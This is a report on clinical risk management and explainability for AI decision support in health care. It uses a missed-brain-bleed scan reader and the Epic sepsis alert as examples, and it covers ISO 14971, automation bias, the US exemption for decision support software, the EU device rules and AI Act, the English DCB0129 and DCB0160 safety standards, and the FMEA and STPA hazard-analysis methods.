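# Clinical risk management and explainability for AI in high-stakes health care decisions

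## AI in clinical decisions, and why explanation became a safety question

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk score or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Programmers wrote the rules behind these tools by hand, and anyone could look them up. Many newer tools use machine learning. Developers fit a model to thousands of past cases, and even they may be unable to say why it gives a certain answer for a certain patient.

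Some of a clinical AI tool's answers will be wrong. The manufacturer and the hospital have to show that these errors will not do unacceptable harm, and they often argue that a doctor or nurse, helped by an explanation on the screen, will notice a wrong answer and overrule it. Clinical risk management means finding out how a tool could hurt patients and reducing that risk. Explainability research tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people, and it bears on clinical risk when a clinician has to decide whether to believe an output.

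### Four kinds of tool

Image-reading software examines a scan or a tissue slide and marks suspected disease. Aidoc sells a program that checks CT scans of the head for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). In commercial use it is a triage aid that flags a suspected bleed so that a radiologist reads that scan sooner. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran it for three months in the emergency department of Geneva University Hospitals, alongside the trainee radiologists (residents) on call. For each scan with a suspected bleed, the program produced a heat map, a patch of colour laid over the suspicious area.

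A risk score estimates how likely a future event is, and an alert fires when the score crosses a threshold. One example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Such a score is harder to check than a marked scan, because a radiologist can examine the marked area for bleeding, while the event a risk score predicts has not happened yet.

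Some AI tools recommend treatments. OncoFlow, which does this for cancer care, went through the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works through the problems of real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes OncoFlow's two stages. One model extracts facts from the patient's record, and a second matches them to treatments, using national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. The cancer team receives a summary, the proposed options and the steps that led to them. Participants in the March 2025 workshop noted that a model that reads only the health record can miss a patient's social circumstances and preferences.

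A language-model assistant generates free text in response to whatever its user types or uploads. *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports that the chatbot detected 89.9% of the bleeds on head CTs and correctly cleared 84.8% of the scans without one. Those figures warrant some caution because this was a case-control study, in which researchers select scans with and without bleeds instead of taking scans as they come in. In an earlier test with a different prompt, ChatGPT-4o detected only 79.2% of bleeds and correctly cleared only 57.5% of scans without one.

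The assistants also make it harder to distinguish medical devices from general-purpose software, a distinction the rest of the field depends on. A medical device comes with an intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for, who should use it and in what setting. A general chatbot typically has no such statement for head scans. Yet the MHRA report mentions research in which a language model, prompted to act as a doctor, produced recommendations similar to those of a regulated device.

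### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one in which an error can cause death or serious, lasting injury, often with little time to correct it. The stakes depend on how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes how manufacturers can grade injuries, from discomfort and minor harm that heals, through permanent impairment, to injuries that threaten life. A decision that could permanently take away the use of a patient's arm therefore has higher stakes than one that could lead to a second blood test.

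Time matters because an error can be corrected only if someone finds it soon enough. According to the systematic review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, nearly half of the deaths from bleeding in the skull occur within the first 24 hours, so a senior radiologist who finds a missed bleed the next morning may be too late. A wrong cancer recommendation can be just as lethal, but a team normally reviews it and has longer to spot the mistake.

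The danger of an error also depends on whether anyone notices it. When the system raises a false alarm, somebody has to look at the flagged scan and can see that nothing is there. A miss produces no flag or coloured patch, so a busy reader has no reason to look twice. If two errors are equally severe, the one that is harder to notice is therefore usually more dangerous.

### Hazard, harm and risk in a missed brain bleed

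Suppose an elderly man arrives at an emergency department after a fall. His CT scan shows a layer of blood three millimetres thick along the falx, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain. The AI software does not flag the scan. The resident on duty, who has other patients waiting, sees no flag, reads the scan as clear and sends the man home. The bleed grows and leaves him with permanent brain damage.

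ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard known as ISO 14971, defines a term for each part of this story. The brain damage is the harm, which the standard defines as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The missed bleed is the hazard, a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard, as when the man walks out of the hospital with a bleed that nobody knows about. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity. A risk control is a measure that lowers either one, such as a rule that a senior radiologist must read every head scan before the patient leaves. The risk that remains after these controls are in place is the residual risk. The standard does not require it to be zero, and defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

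The probability in that definition is the probability of harm, which people easily confuse with the software's error rate. The Geneva figures show how much the two can differ. Among 2,153 emergency scans, 331 showed a bleed, and the software missed 53 of these. Of the missed bleeds, 27 were subdural, just under the brain's outer membrane, and most of those were only 2 to 5 millimetres thick and ran along the falx or a neighbouring membrane. Residents reading the same scans missed 12 bleeds, six of which the software had flagged. Working on their own, the residents therefore found 47 of the 53 bleeds the software missed, and both missed the other six. Those 47 errors would not have hurt a patient as long as the residents kept reading scans as they did in the study.

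The radiologists read that way without seeing the software's output, because Pedrini and colleagues stored it where the radiologists had no access. But a resident who sees a triage aid's output every night may come to treat an unflagged scan as a clear one. ISO calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

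The study covers one hospital and version 1.0 of the software. It treated the senior radiologist's final report as correct, so it would not count a bleed that the senior radiologist also missed. Other hospitals that tested the same product found that it detected 68% to 92% of bleeds, compared with 84% in Geneva. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled detection rate of about 90% for commercial systems.

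"Risk" has a second meaning that causes trouble when hospital managers, engineers and safety staff meet. General standards on AI define it as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. Under that definition, a delay in installing the scan reader is a risk to the hospital's plans even if no patient is harmed. A register full of such entries can look thorough and still contain nothing about the man with the bleed. ISO (2026), in the final draft of its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, says that the general definition suits organisational and business risk, while health care defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. The rest of this report uses the health care definition.

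### Opaque models and what an explanation is

A neural network that reads scans takes the brightness of every point in the image and passes those values through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training sets the numbers used in each layer, often millions of them, and no single number stands for "blood" or "bone". An engineer can print them all out and still not know why the model flagged one scan and not another. People call such a model a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot trace how one leads to the other. Commercial secrecy makes models even harder to understand, since vendors seldom disclose in full how they trained a model or on which patients.

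Some models are simple enough for a clinician to follow from input to output. The MHRA report cites earlier work by the agency, which found that the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth and that simpler models may perform as well and be safer. The report gives no figures for this claim, which is a strong one to make about every medical task.

When a model stays opaque, developers add an explanation. The ISO draft defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a form that humans can understand. A note to the definition adds that an explanation answers the question "Why?" without trying to argue that the chosen course was the best. A good explanation can therefore accompany a wrong answer, so having an explanation is not evidence that the answer is right.

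A local explanation accounts for one output for one patient, as the heat map does, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general. Participants in the MHRA workshop saw local explanations as more relevant to clinicians and global ones as useful to regulators and policymakers. That division looks doubtful for missed bleeds, because the program in Geneva coloured only the scans it judged positive, so an overlooked bleed came with no local explanation. The program detected 98% of cases with several types of bleeding at once but only two of the eight chronic subdural bleeds. A resident who knew this would have reason to look closely at the unflagged scan of a patient who fell some weeks ago.

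The most important distinction is between an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the model's output, and its plausibility, the degree to which it seems convincing to a reader. For example, a heat map might highlight a real bleed when the model was in fact responding to a head clamp at the edge of the image. The radiologist would accept the explanation, and the next patient with a clamp and no bleed would get a false alarm. The MHRA report warns that many explanation methods do not reveal how a model works, but add a layer of interpretation that may itself need explaining. Participants also suggested comparing explanations with what experienced clinicians find plausible. This is worth doing, but it cannot establish faithfulness, because an explanation can match a doctor's reasoning and have little to do with how the model produced its output.

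### The clinician as the safeguard

In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the conditions under which some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, which Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces, is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on it. This condition links explanation to safety because regulators expect clinicians to catch errors, and seeing the basis for an output is supposed to make that possible.

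The opposing worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA points to this danger, especially under time pressure. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Distrust alone does not achieve this, since a doctor who ignores every output loses the benefit of the correct ones.

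Based on the counts from Geneva, the same software could halve the number of bleeds residents miss or more than quadruple it, depending on how they use it. Working alone, the residents missed 12 bleeds. With perfectly appropriate reliance, they would have accepted the software's six correct flags on those scans, dismissed its 101 false alarms and kept to their own readings everywhere else, leaving six missed bleeds. If they had adopted the software's verdict every time, they would have missed 53. Real residents would fall somewhere in between, and a senior radiologist would still check their reports.

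An explanation could help residents catch an error or lead them to accept it. Some of the false alarms in Geneva came from harmless calcium deposits, which the heat map coloured. A resident who looks under the colour and recognises calcium can quickly catch the error. A less experienced or more tired resident may take the official-looking colour on a bright spot as confirmation of the alarm.

Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that explanations let clinicians accept or override an output with confidence. They worried that too little detail could lead to blind trust, that too much could overload people, and that clinicians may begin to doubt their own judgement when they go against the machine. Some asked how a person is supposed to detect a flaw in the model's logic in practice. These were informed opinions rather than measured effects, and the MHRA does not present them as formal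 policy.

An uncaught error does the most damage in an emergency, when the doctor has the least time to read an explanation. The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may leave no time for independent review. However, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical.

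Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch the software's errors has to be tested, and the answer may differ between an overnight head scan and a scheduled cancer meeting. Asking clinicians whether they found the explanation helpful is not enough, because their answers mostly reflect how plausible the explanation seemed. A proper test needs to include cases in which the software is wrong, without telling clinicians which ones, and compare how many errors they miss with and without the explanation.

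## Establishing which rules apply and who must meet them

Whether anyone must run such a test before a hospital starts using a tool depends on where the hospital is and how the law there classifies the tool. A company that sells the same scan reader in England, the United States and France faces three sets of rules, which treat explanations differently. In England, a tool's safety documents can include an explanation as one of the risk controls. In the United States, an explanation can help a tool fall outside medical device regulation. European Union law requires manufacturers to give users enough information to interpret an output, but even a good explanation does not exempt a device from regulation.

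### Whether the tool is a medical device

In all three places, software is broadly a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease. Regulators infer this intent mainly from the manufacturer's claims on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. A program that only stores head scans normally isn't a medical device, but it becomes one once the company adds a feature that marks bleeds.

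Because of this reliance on claims, a general chatbot can comment on a head scan without counting as a device. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on an approach to intended purpose that considers a product's functions, design and context of use. If the MHRA adopts that approach, a disclaimer in the terms of service would probably protect a chatbot's maker less than it does now.

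### The two English safety standards

England has two further standards for health IT, which also cover systems that are often not medical devices, such as electronic patient records. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products, such as hospital trusts and GP practices. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in clinical risk management, and to keep three main documents:

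- The clinical risk management plan sets out who will do the safety work and what level of risk the company will accept.
- The hazard log records each hazard with its causes, its risk rating, its controls and the evidence for them.
- The clinical safety case report argues from that evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

DCB0160 requires the hospital to appoint its own clinical safety officer and to write its own plan, log and report for the system as its staff will use it.

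The hospital has to repeat the manufacturer's risk assessment because it knows things the manufacturer does not. The manufacturer of a scan reader may know that the software tends to miss thin bleeds along the falx, but not that a resident at this hospital works alone from midnight and can send patients home before a senior radiologist has looked at their scans. The manufacturer's hazard log may rate a missed bleed as tolerable on the assumption that a radiologist reads every scan carefully, but only the hospital can make sure that happens. If the hospital copies the log into its own file, nobody has checked whether the assumption holds there. Similarly, the manufacturer can show that the heat map explaining the software's output appears on the screen, but the hospital has to find out what its residents do when they see it.

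The standards are less binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) calls both of them mandatory, but NHS England explains in the supporting information that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. In English public law, this generally means that a body must consider a standard properly and needs a good reason to depart from it. A trust would be in breach if it never consulted DCB0160, but might not be if it departed from the standard for a sound, recorded reason.

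Parliament has since created stronger powers. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows the duty to be extended to IT suppliers. Neither makes the 2018 versions binding, but NHS England expects future revisions to use both powers. For now, the pressure on a manufacturer to meet DCB0129 comes largely from NHS buyers, who ask for the safety documents before signing a contract.

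NHS England also concedes that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, machine learning and ambient voice technology (software that drafts notes from the audio of a consultation). It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and listed AI governance among the critical gaps. Participants widely supported tiered requirements that become stricter as risk increases, and they consistently said current compliance checks were insufficient.

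The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England will publish an analysis of the responses before it revises anything. The 2018 texts do not specifically require testing an explanation. A safety officer can still list a misleading heat map in the hazard log as a cause of harm if she thinks to do so.

### The National Commission and the government's response

The device rules are also under review. In September 2025 the MHRA launched an expert advisory body to propose a new framework for AI in health care, though the body has no statutory powers. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reports in its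 statement *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the framework restricts innovation. Both complaints can be right, because a slow approval process can still miss errors that harm patients.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, 23 cover regulation over a product's whole life, 11 cover the responsibilities of everyone involved, and 10 cover transparency and predictability. Recommendation 28 calls for contracts that set out who is responsible for what, including who delivers the required risk controls. For example, if the manufacturer's hazard log for a scan reader assumes that a senior radiologist will check every scan before discharge, the contract would have to name the hospital as the party that provides the radiologist.

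The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, which would let a promising product reach patients under controlled conditions while evidence builds. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* calls this an "L plate" system, after the plates learner drivers display in Britain, in which health professionals would try out new models under close supervision.

The comparison depends on how good the supervision is. A driving instructor can see the road and has a brake pedal, but a doctor supervising scan-reading software may not notice a bleed that the software fails to flag. The early stages could avoid part of this problem by copying the Geneva study, in which the researchers hid the software's output from the radiologists. This silent running measures the software's errors without exposing anyone to them. It can't show how doctors behave once they see the output,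 so a later stage would have to test that before the supervision loosens.

Another proposal is to inform users through model cards, which briefly summarize how a model was built and how well it performs, and through labels that change as the product does. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) predicts wider use of both. Cards and labels are global explanations. For example, a card could list the kinds of bleed that the software tends to miss.

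The proposal to watch most closely for decision support, which techUK welcomes, would clarify when "certain low-risk decision support tools" are not medical devices. British regulators would then have to decide what a tool must do to qualify for an exemption, a question Congress answered for the United States in 2016. If they make a visible explanation the condition, they will face the same argument as in the United States about whether that is enough.

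The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. Acceptance changed no law. Burges Salmon lists what should come next:

- By December 2026, the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to a model and the regulator agrees to them in advance.
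- By spring 2027, it intends to consult on which software counts as a device and how to classify it.
- Also by spring 2027, it has promised a detailed plan with responsibilities and deadlines.

A preliminary version of that plan should appear by the end of 2026, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report.

Larger changes need legislation. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that the government's health bill includes a power to create a licensing regime under which the MHRA could assess devices directly. Private organisations called approved bodies now do much of that work. The bill leaves the details to later regulations. In late November, Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) still described the framework as under development. A manufacturer preparing its documents this winter therefore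 works under the amended 2002 device regulations and safety standards from 2018.

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explained how it reads that exclusion in its January 2026 guidance. A piece of software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria:

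1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
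4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the intent is not for her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The scan reader fails the first criterion because it analyses images, and explaining its output cannot change that. Software for patients or their families fails the third. The fourth criterion therefore matters most for tools that analyse written records and give doctors recommendations, including many risk scores and treatment recommenders.

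To satisfy the fourth criterion under the guidance, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, users and patients. It should also list the information the software needs and describe in plain language how the method works, what data it is based on and how the developers validated it. The doctor should see the relevant facts about the patient being treated and any input that is missing or looks wrong.

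Most of this is global information, and none of it requires the developer to trace the calculation inside a neural network. "Basis" here means roughly the evidence a doctor would need to reach her own conclusion. This requirement is sensible, since model weights would not help her do that. However, an account can satisfy the criterion without accurately describing how the model produced a particular output.

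Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy.

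The old rule inadvertently encouraged developers to pad lists with treatments that no specialist would choose. But a list also lets doctors compare options, while a single recommendation leaves them only its stated basis to check. The developer is also the first to judge that no other option is appropriate, and if that judgement is wrong, doctors won't see an alternative they needed to consider.

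Software for time-critical decisions remains a device whatever it displays, because those decisions leave no time for independent review. This rule clearly covers an alarm for a stroke in progress and clearly excludes an estimate of heart disease risk over ten years. Covington's complaint that the agency left the boundary vague matters for the tools in between, such as a risk score covering the next few days.

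Suppose a company offers an American hospital a cancer treatment recommender similar to OncoFlow. The tool could match a patient's record to published guidelines (version A) or use a neural network trained on the outcomes of past patients (version B).

| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: it reads only the written record | Met: it reads only the written record |
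| Medical information | Met: it uses the tumour's stage, written test results and guidelines | Met: it uses the tumour's stage and written test results |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met: it lists suitable treatments for the cancer team | Met: it ranks suitable treatments for the cancer team |
| Basis open to independent review | Met: it shows the facts it used and the guideline passage behind each option | Not met: it shows a score for each treatment and no reasons |
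| Result | Not a device | Device |

The two versions might recommend the same treatment for most patients, and version B might even be more accurate. Their legal status differs only because of what the doctor can review. Version A would also become a device if it analysed the tissue slide directly, because it would then fail the first criterion.

Version A can still harm someone. If it misreads the pathology report and records a tumour as hormone-sensitive when it is not, the treatment will be wrong for this woman, even though the guideline passage on the screen is genuine and the reasoning from it is sound. Her doctor will catch the error only by comparing the extracted fact with the original report. The fourth criterion requires that the doctor be able to make that comparison, but it does not require evidence of how often doctors do so.

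### Explanation as a way around review

That gap supports a serious objection to the American approach. A company with version B can take it through FDA review or add enough explanation to argue that it no longer needs review. The second route is likely to be cheaper, so the company has a commercial reason to write an explanation that looks sufficient, and much less reason to find out whether it helps doctors catch errors. No one outside the company has to check the explanation before the first patient is treated. The statute also refers to intent, so if the maker did not intend doctors to rely on the tool, it does not automatically become a device when busy doctors do.

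Defenders of the exemption can reply that Congress wanted to spare software that serves the same purpose as a textbook. The FDA doesn't clear printed guidelines, and a program that finds the right page for a doctor seems no more dangerous. If every such program needed review, hospitals might get fewer of them and wait longer for corrections. The exemption also excludes software for images, signals and time-critical decisions, which covers many of the cases in which a doctor would struggle to catch an error. Congress also let the FDA bring an exempt type of software back under device law if the agency finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

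The reply works well for version A, whose recommendations a doctor can compare with a guideline that exists independently of the software. It works less well for a tool that learned its recommendations from data, because the doctor has nothing outside the software to compare them with and must rely on the company's summary of its own method. The backstop is also weaker than it looks, because manufacturers must report serious injuries linked to their devices but not those linked to software that is not a device. The FDA may therefore hear little about the harm that would justify a finding.

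"Not a device" means that a tool falls outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and a hospital should not treat the label as evidence of safety. The United States has no federal counterpart to DCB0160 requiring hospitals to build their own safety cases. A careful hospital would still test whether its doctors catch the tool's errors.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent to the American exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher. It falls into class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. On that wording, software that reads scans and influences whether a patient with a brain bleed goes home looks like class III,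 although EU guidance puts software that merely informs a decision in a lower class. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must assess all software in class IIa or higher.

That assessment also triggers the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess it. Most AI decision support in European hospitals will therefore have to meet both laws. Three articles of the Act bear directly on explanation and oversight:

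- Article 9 requires the manufacturer to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. It can combine this with the risk management that device law already demands, for which most companies follow ISO 14971.
- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain an output.
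- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

The words "where applicable" in Article 13 mean that the Act does not require a local explanation for every output. A manufacturer could argue that good instructions and honest accuracy figures are enough for an AI system that reads scans. That argument has some merit, because a heat map reveals little about a missed bleed.

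Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy a lenient assessor, but a tired resident who knows about automation bias can still assume a scan is normal because the software didn't flag it. The hospital's duties under Article 26 include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would be hard to argue that a first-year resident has the authority to overrule the software if her department expects her to justify every disagreement with it.

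These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Until August 2028, the hospital in Lyon can buy a scan reader that has a device certificate but does not yet meet Articles 9, 13 and 14.

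The duties may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers are also unsure where the current boundaries lie. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, warned in response to a consultation on classifying high-risk AI that devices combining hand-written rules with AI face legal uncertainty. A sepsis alert could be one such device if it uses a learned score and a fixed rule that decides when to sound the alarm.

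### What patients can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. Being a medical device does not put a system on that list, so the right does not cover every patient whose care involves AI. The list does include systems for triaging emergency patients. A patient whom software ranked as non-urgent at the hospital entrance could therefore have a claim if the decision significantly affected him and he believes it harmed his health. The position of the man with the missed brain bleed is less clear, because the software in his case sorted scans for a radiologist, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as triaging patients.

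If the right does apply, the hospital must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It might tell the man with the bleed that the software did not flag his scan, that the resident knew this when she read it, and that no senior radiologist looked at it before he left. He would not need an explanation of the network's layers to understand what went wrong.

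The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers a second route, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that a machine makes alone. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Hospitals will usually answer that a doctor made the decision. But in an earlier case about credit scores, the same court treated a score as an automated decision because lenders drew heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score, although the credit case does not settle the matter for medicine.

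In the UK, discussion has centred on whether patients should know that AI played a part in their care. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that patients told the Commission they want to know, and that the recommendations include a "proportionate" way to keep them informed. Eastern Eye reports that being informed could become a right. It also mentions a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients may be less willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as a history of substance abuse, if they know that AI is processing the consultation. A doctor who lacks that history may prescribe the wrong drug, so a hospital that starts telling patients about its use of AI should record this risk in its hazard log too.

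## Identifying how the tool could harm patients

ISO 14971 sets an order for identifying hazards. The team first states the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the features that affect safety, and then looks for hazards and the situations that could expose a patient to them.

Sepsis alerts make a good worked example because researchers have tested one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model, unusually often. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the data in each patient's record.

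### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

An intended use for such an alert might read: "The software warns doctors and nurses that an adult in hospital may be developing sepsis, so that they examine the patient sooner." This wording excludes children and people at home, and makes a high score a reason to examine someone rather than a diagnosis. The statement should also say that a low score does not rule out sepsis, because staff will be tempted to use a low score that way.

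Foreseeable misuse of a sepsis alert includes relying on a low score to justify sending a feverish patient home. A children's ward might also switch on an alert meant for adults simply because the software allows it. Manufacturers often respond to such risks with a disclaimer. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates at the February 2026 workshop thought disclaimers were too weak and wanted technical guardrails instead. A sepsis alert could, for example, show no score for a 12-year-old. The delegates were discussing language-model products, and they worried that strict guardrails would push users towards general chatbots with none. This is less of a problem for a hospital alert, because a nurse can't easily switch to another one.

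### Following the output to the patient

The team then maps what happens between the data and the treatment. Suppose a woman had bowel surgery two days ago and an infection is starting in her abdomen:

1. A nurse records her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory reports her blood count.
2. The software calculates a score.
3. If the score passes a set threshold, an alert appears, with a list of the measurements that raised it most.
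4. The nurse reads the alert and calls a doctor.
5. The doctor examines her and decides whether to order blood cultures and antibiotics.

At each step, the team asks how the output could be wrong, late, missing, misread or over-trusted. The output is wrong if the woman has sepsis but her score is low. It is late if the nurse takes her measurements at six and types them in at eight. A late score can delay treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

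A tool can fail to produce an output, and someone who sees no alert may take the patient to be low-risk. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. For this reason, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four American health systems.

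A score is also easy to misread. A doctor could reasonably take a score of 60 to mean a 60% chance of sepsis, but Dutta and colleagues warn that it does not. Finally, a nurse who has come to rely on the alert may delay a check because no alert has appeared. Testing the accuracy of the software on its own would not reveal either problem.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each part of a system could fail. In a widely used version described by NASA, engineers define the system and draw its parts as a block diagram. For each part, they identify the possible failures, judge the worst consequences of each, and look for anything that would detect the failure or compensate for it. Then they propose corrections and record the problems they could not correct.

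*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies the method to AI by treating the AI system as another step in the clinical workflow, with an input and an output. It traces faulty predictions to a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. It also scores each failure, and gives the unstable model the worst possible score for how likely staff are to notice it.

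For the woman with the infection, part of an FMEA might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect on the patient | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory link | Her blood count arrives two hours late | Her score stays low while she gets worse | The time stamp on the result |
| Model | It gives her a low score despite the infection | No alert appears | Nothing on the screen |
| Alert | It goes to a doctor who has left for the day | Nobody examines her | A timer for unanswered alerts |
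| Doctor | He blames her fast pulse on pain after surgery | Antibiotics start late | The next set of measurements |

The table makes the team check dull parts such as the laboratory link, which people excited about AI tend to forget. Its weakness is that each row usually covers one failure with everything else working.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, deals with accidents in which no part has broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that each function correctly. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, describe four steps:

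1. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as harm to the patient, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. It draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that could lead to a hazardous state.
4. It works out why each of them might happen.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, as the doctor's order for antibiotics shows. He may fail to order antibiotics when the woman has sepsis. He may order them when she is actually bleeding internally and needs an operation. He may order them hours too late. Or he may stop them too early because her score has fallen.

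The order could come late because of how the doctor and the model affect each other. The model might give a lot of weight to whether anyone has ordered a blood culture, because patients with sepsis in its training data usually had one. If a busy doctor waits for an alert before ordering tests, the score stays low without them, so no alert comes and the doctor keeps waiting. This can happen even though the software works as its developers intended and the doctor follows the hospital's procedure. An FMEA team could find this loop too, but nothing in the FMEA table prompts them to look for it.

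The evidence that STPA finds more than FMEA is mixed. Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that the methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. Neither comparison involved a clinician using AI decision support. It seems sensible to use FMEA for the data feeds, screens and servers, and STPA for the decisions people make with the output.

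What the team includes in its analysis may matter more than the method it picks. Hagiwara and colleagues concentrated on the clinician and the diagnostic system, and left out data quality and algorithmic failures. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to the development of a clinical model, with the data scientists as the main controllers. It identified twelve unsafe control actions, including decisions made without clinicians and label leakage, in which the model's inputs contain information about the answer. A team that analyses only the ward won't find label leakage, although it could be why the alert comes late.

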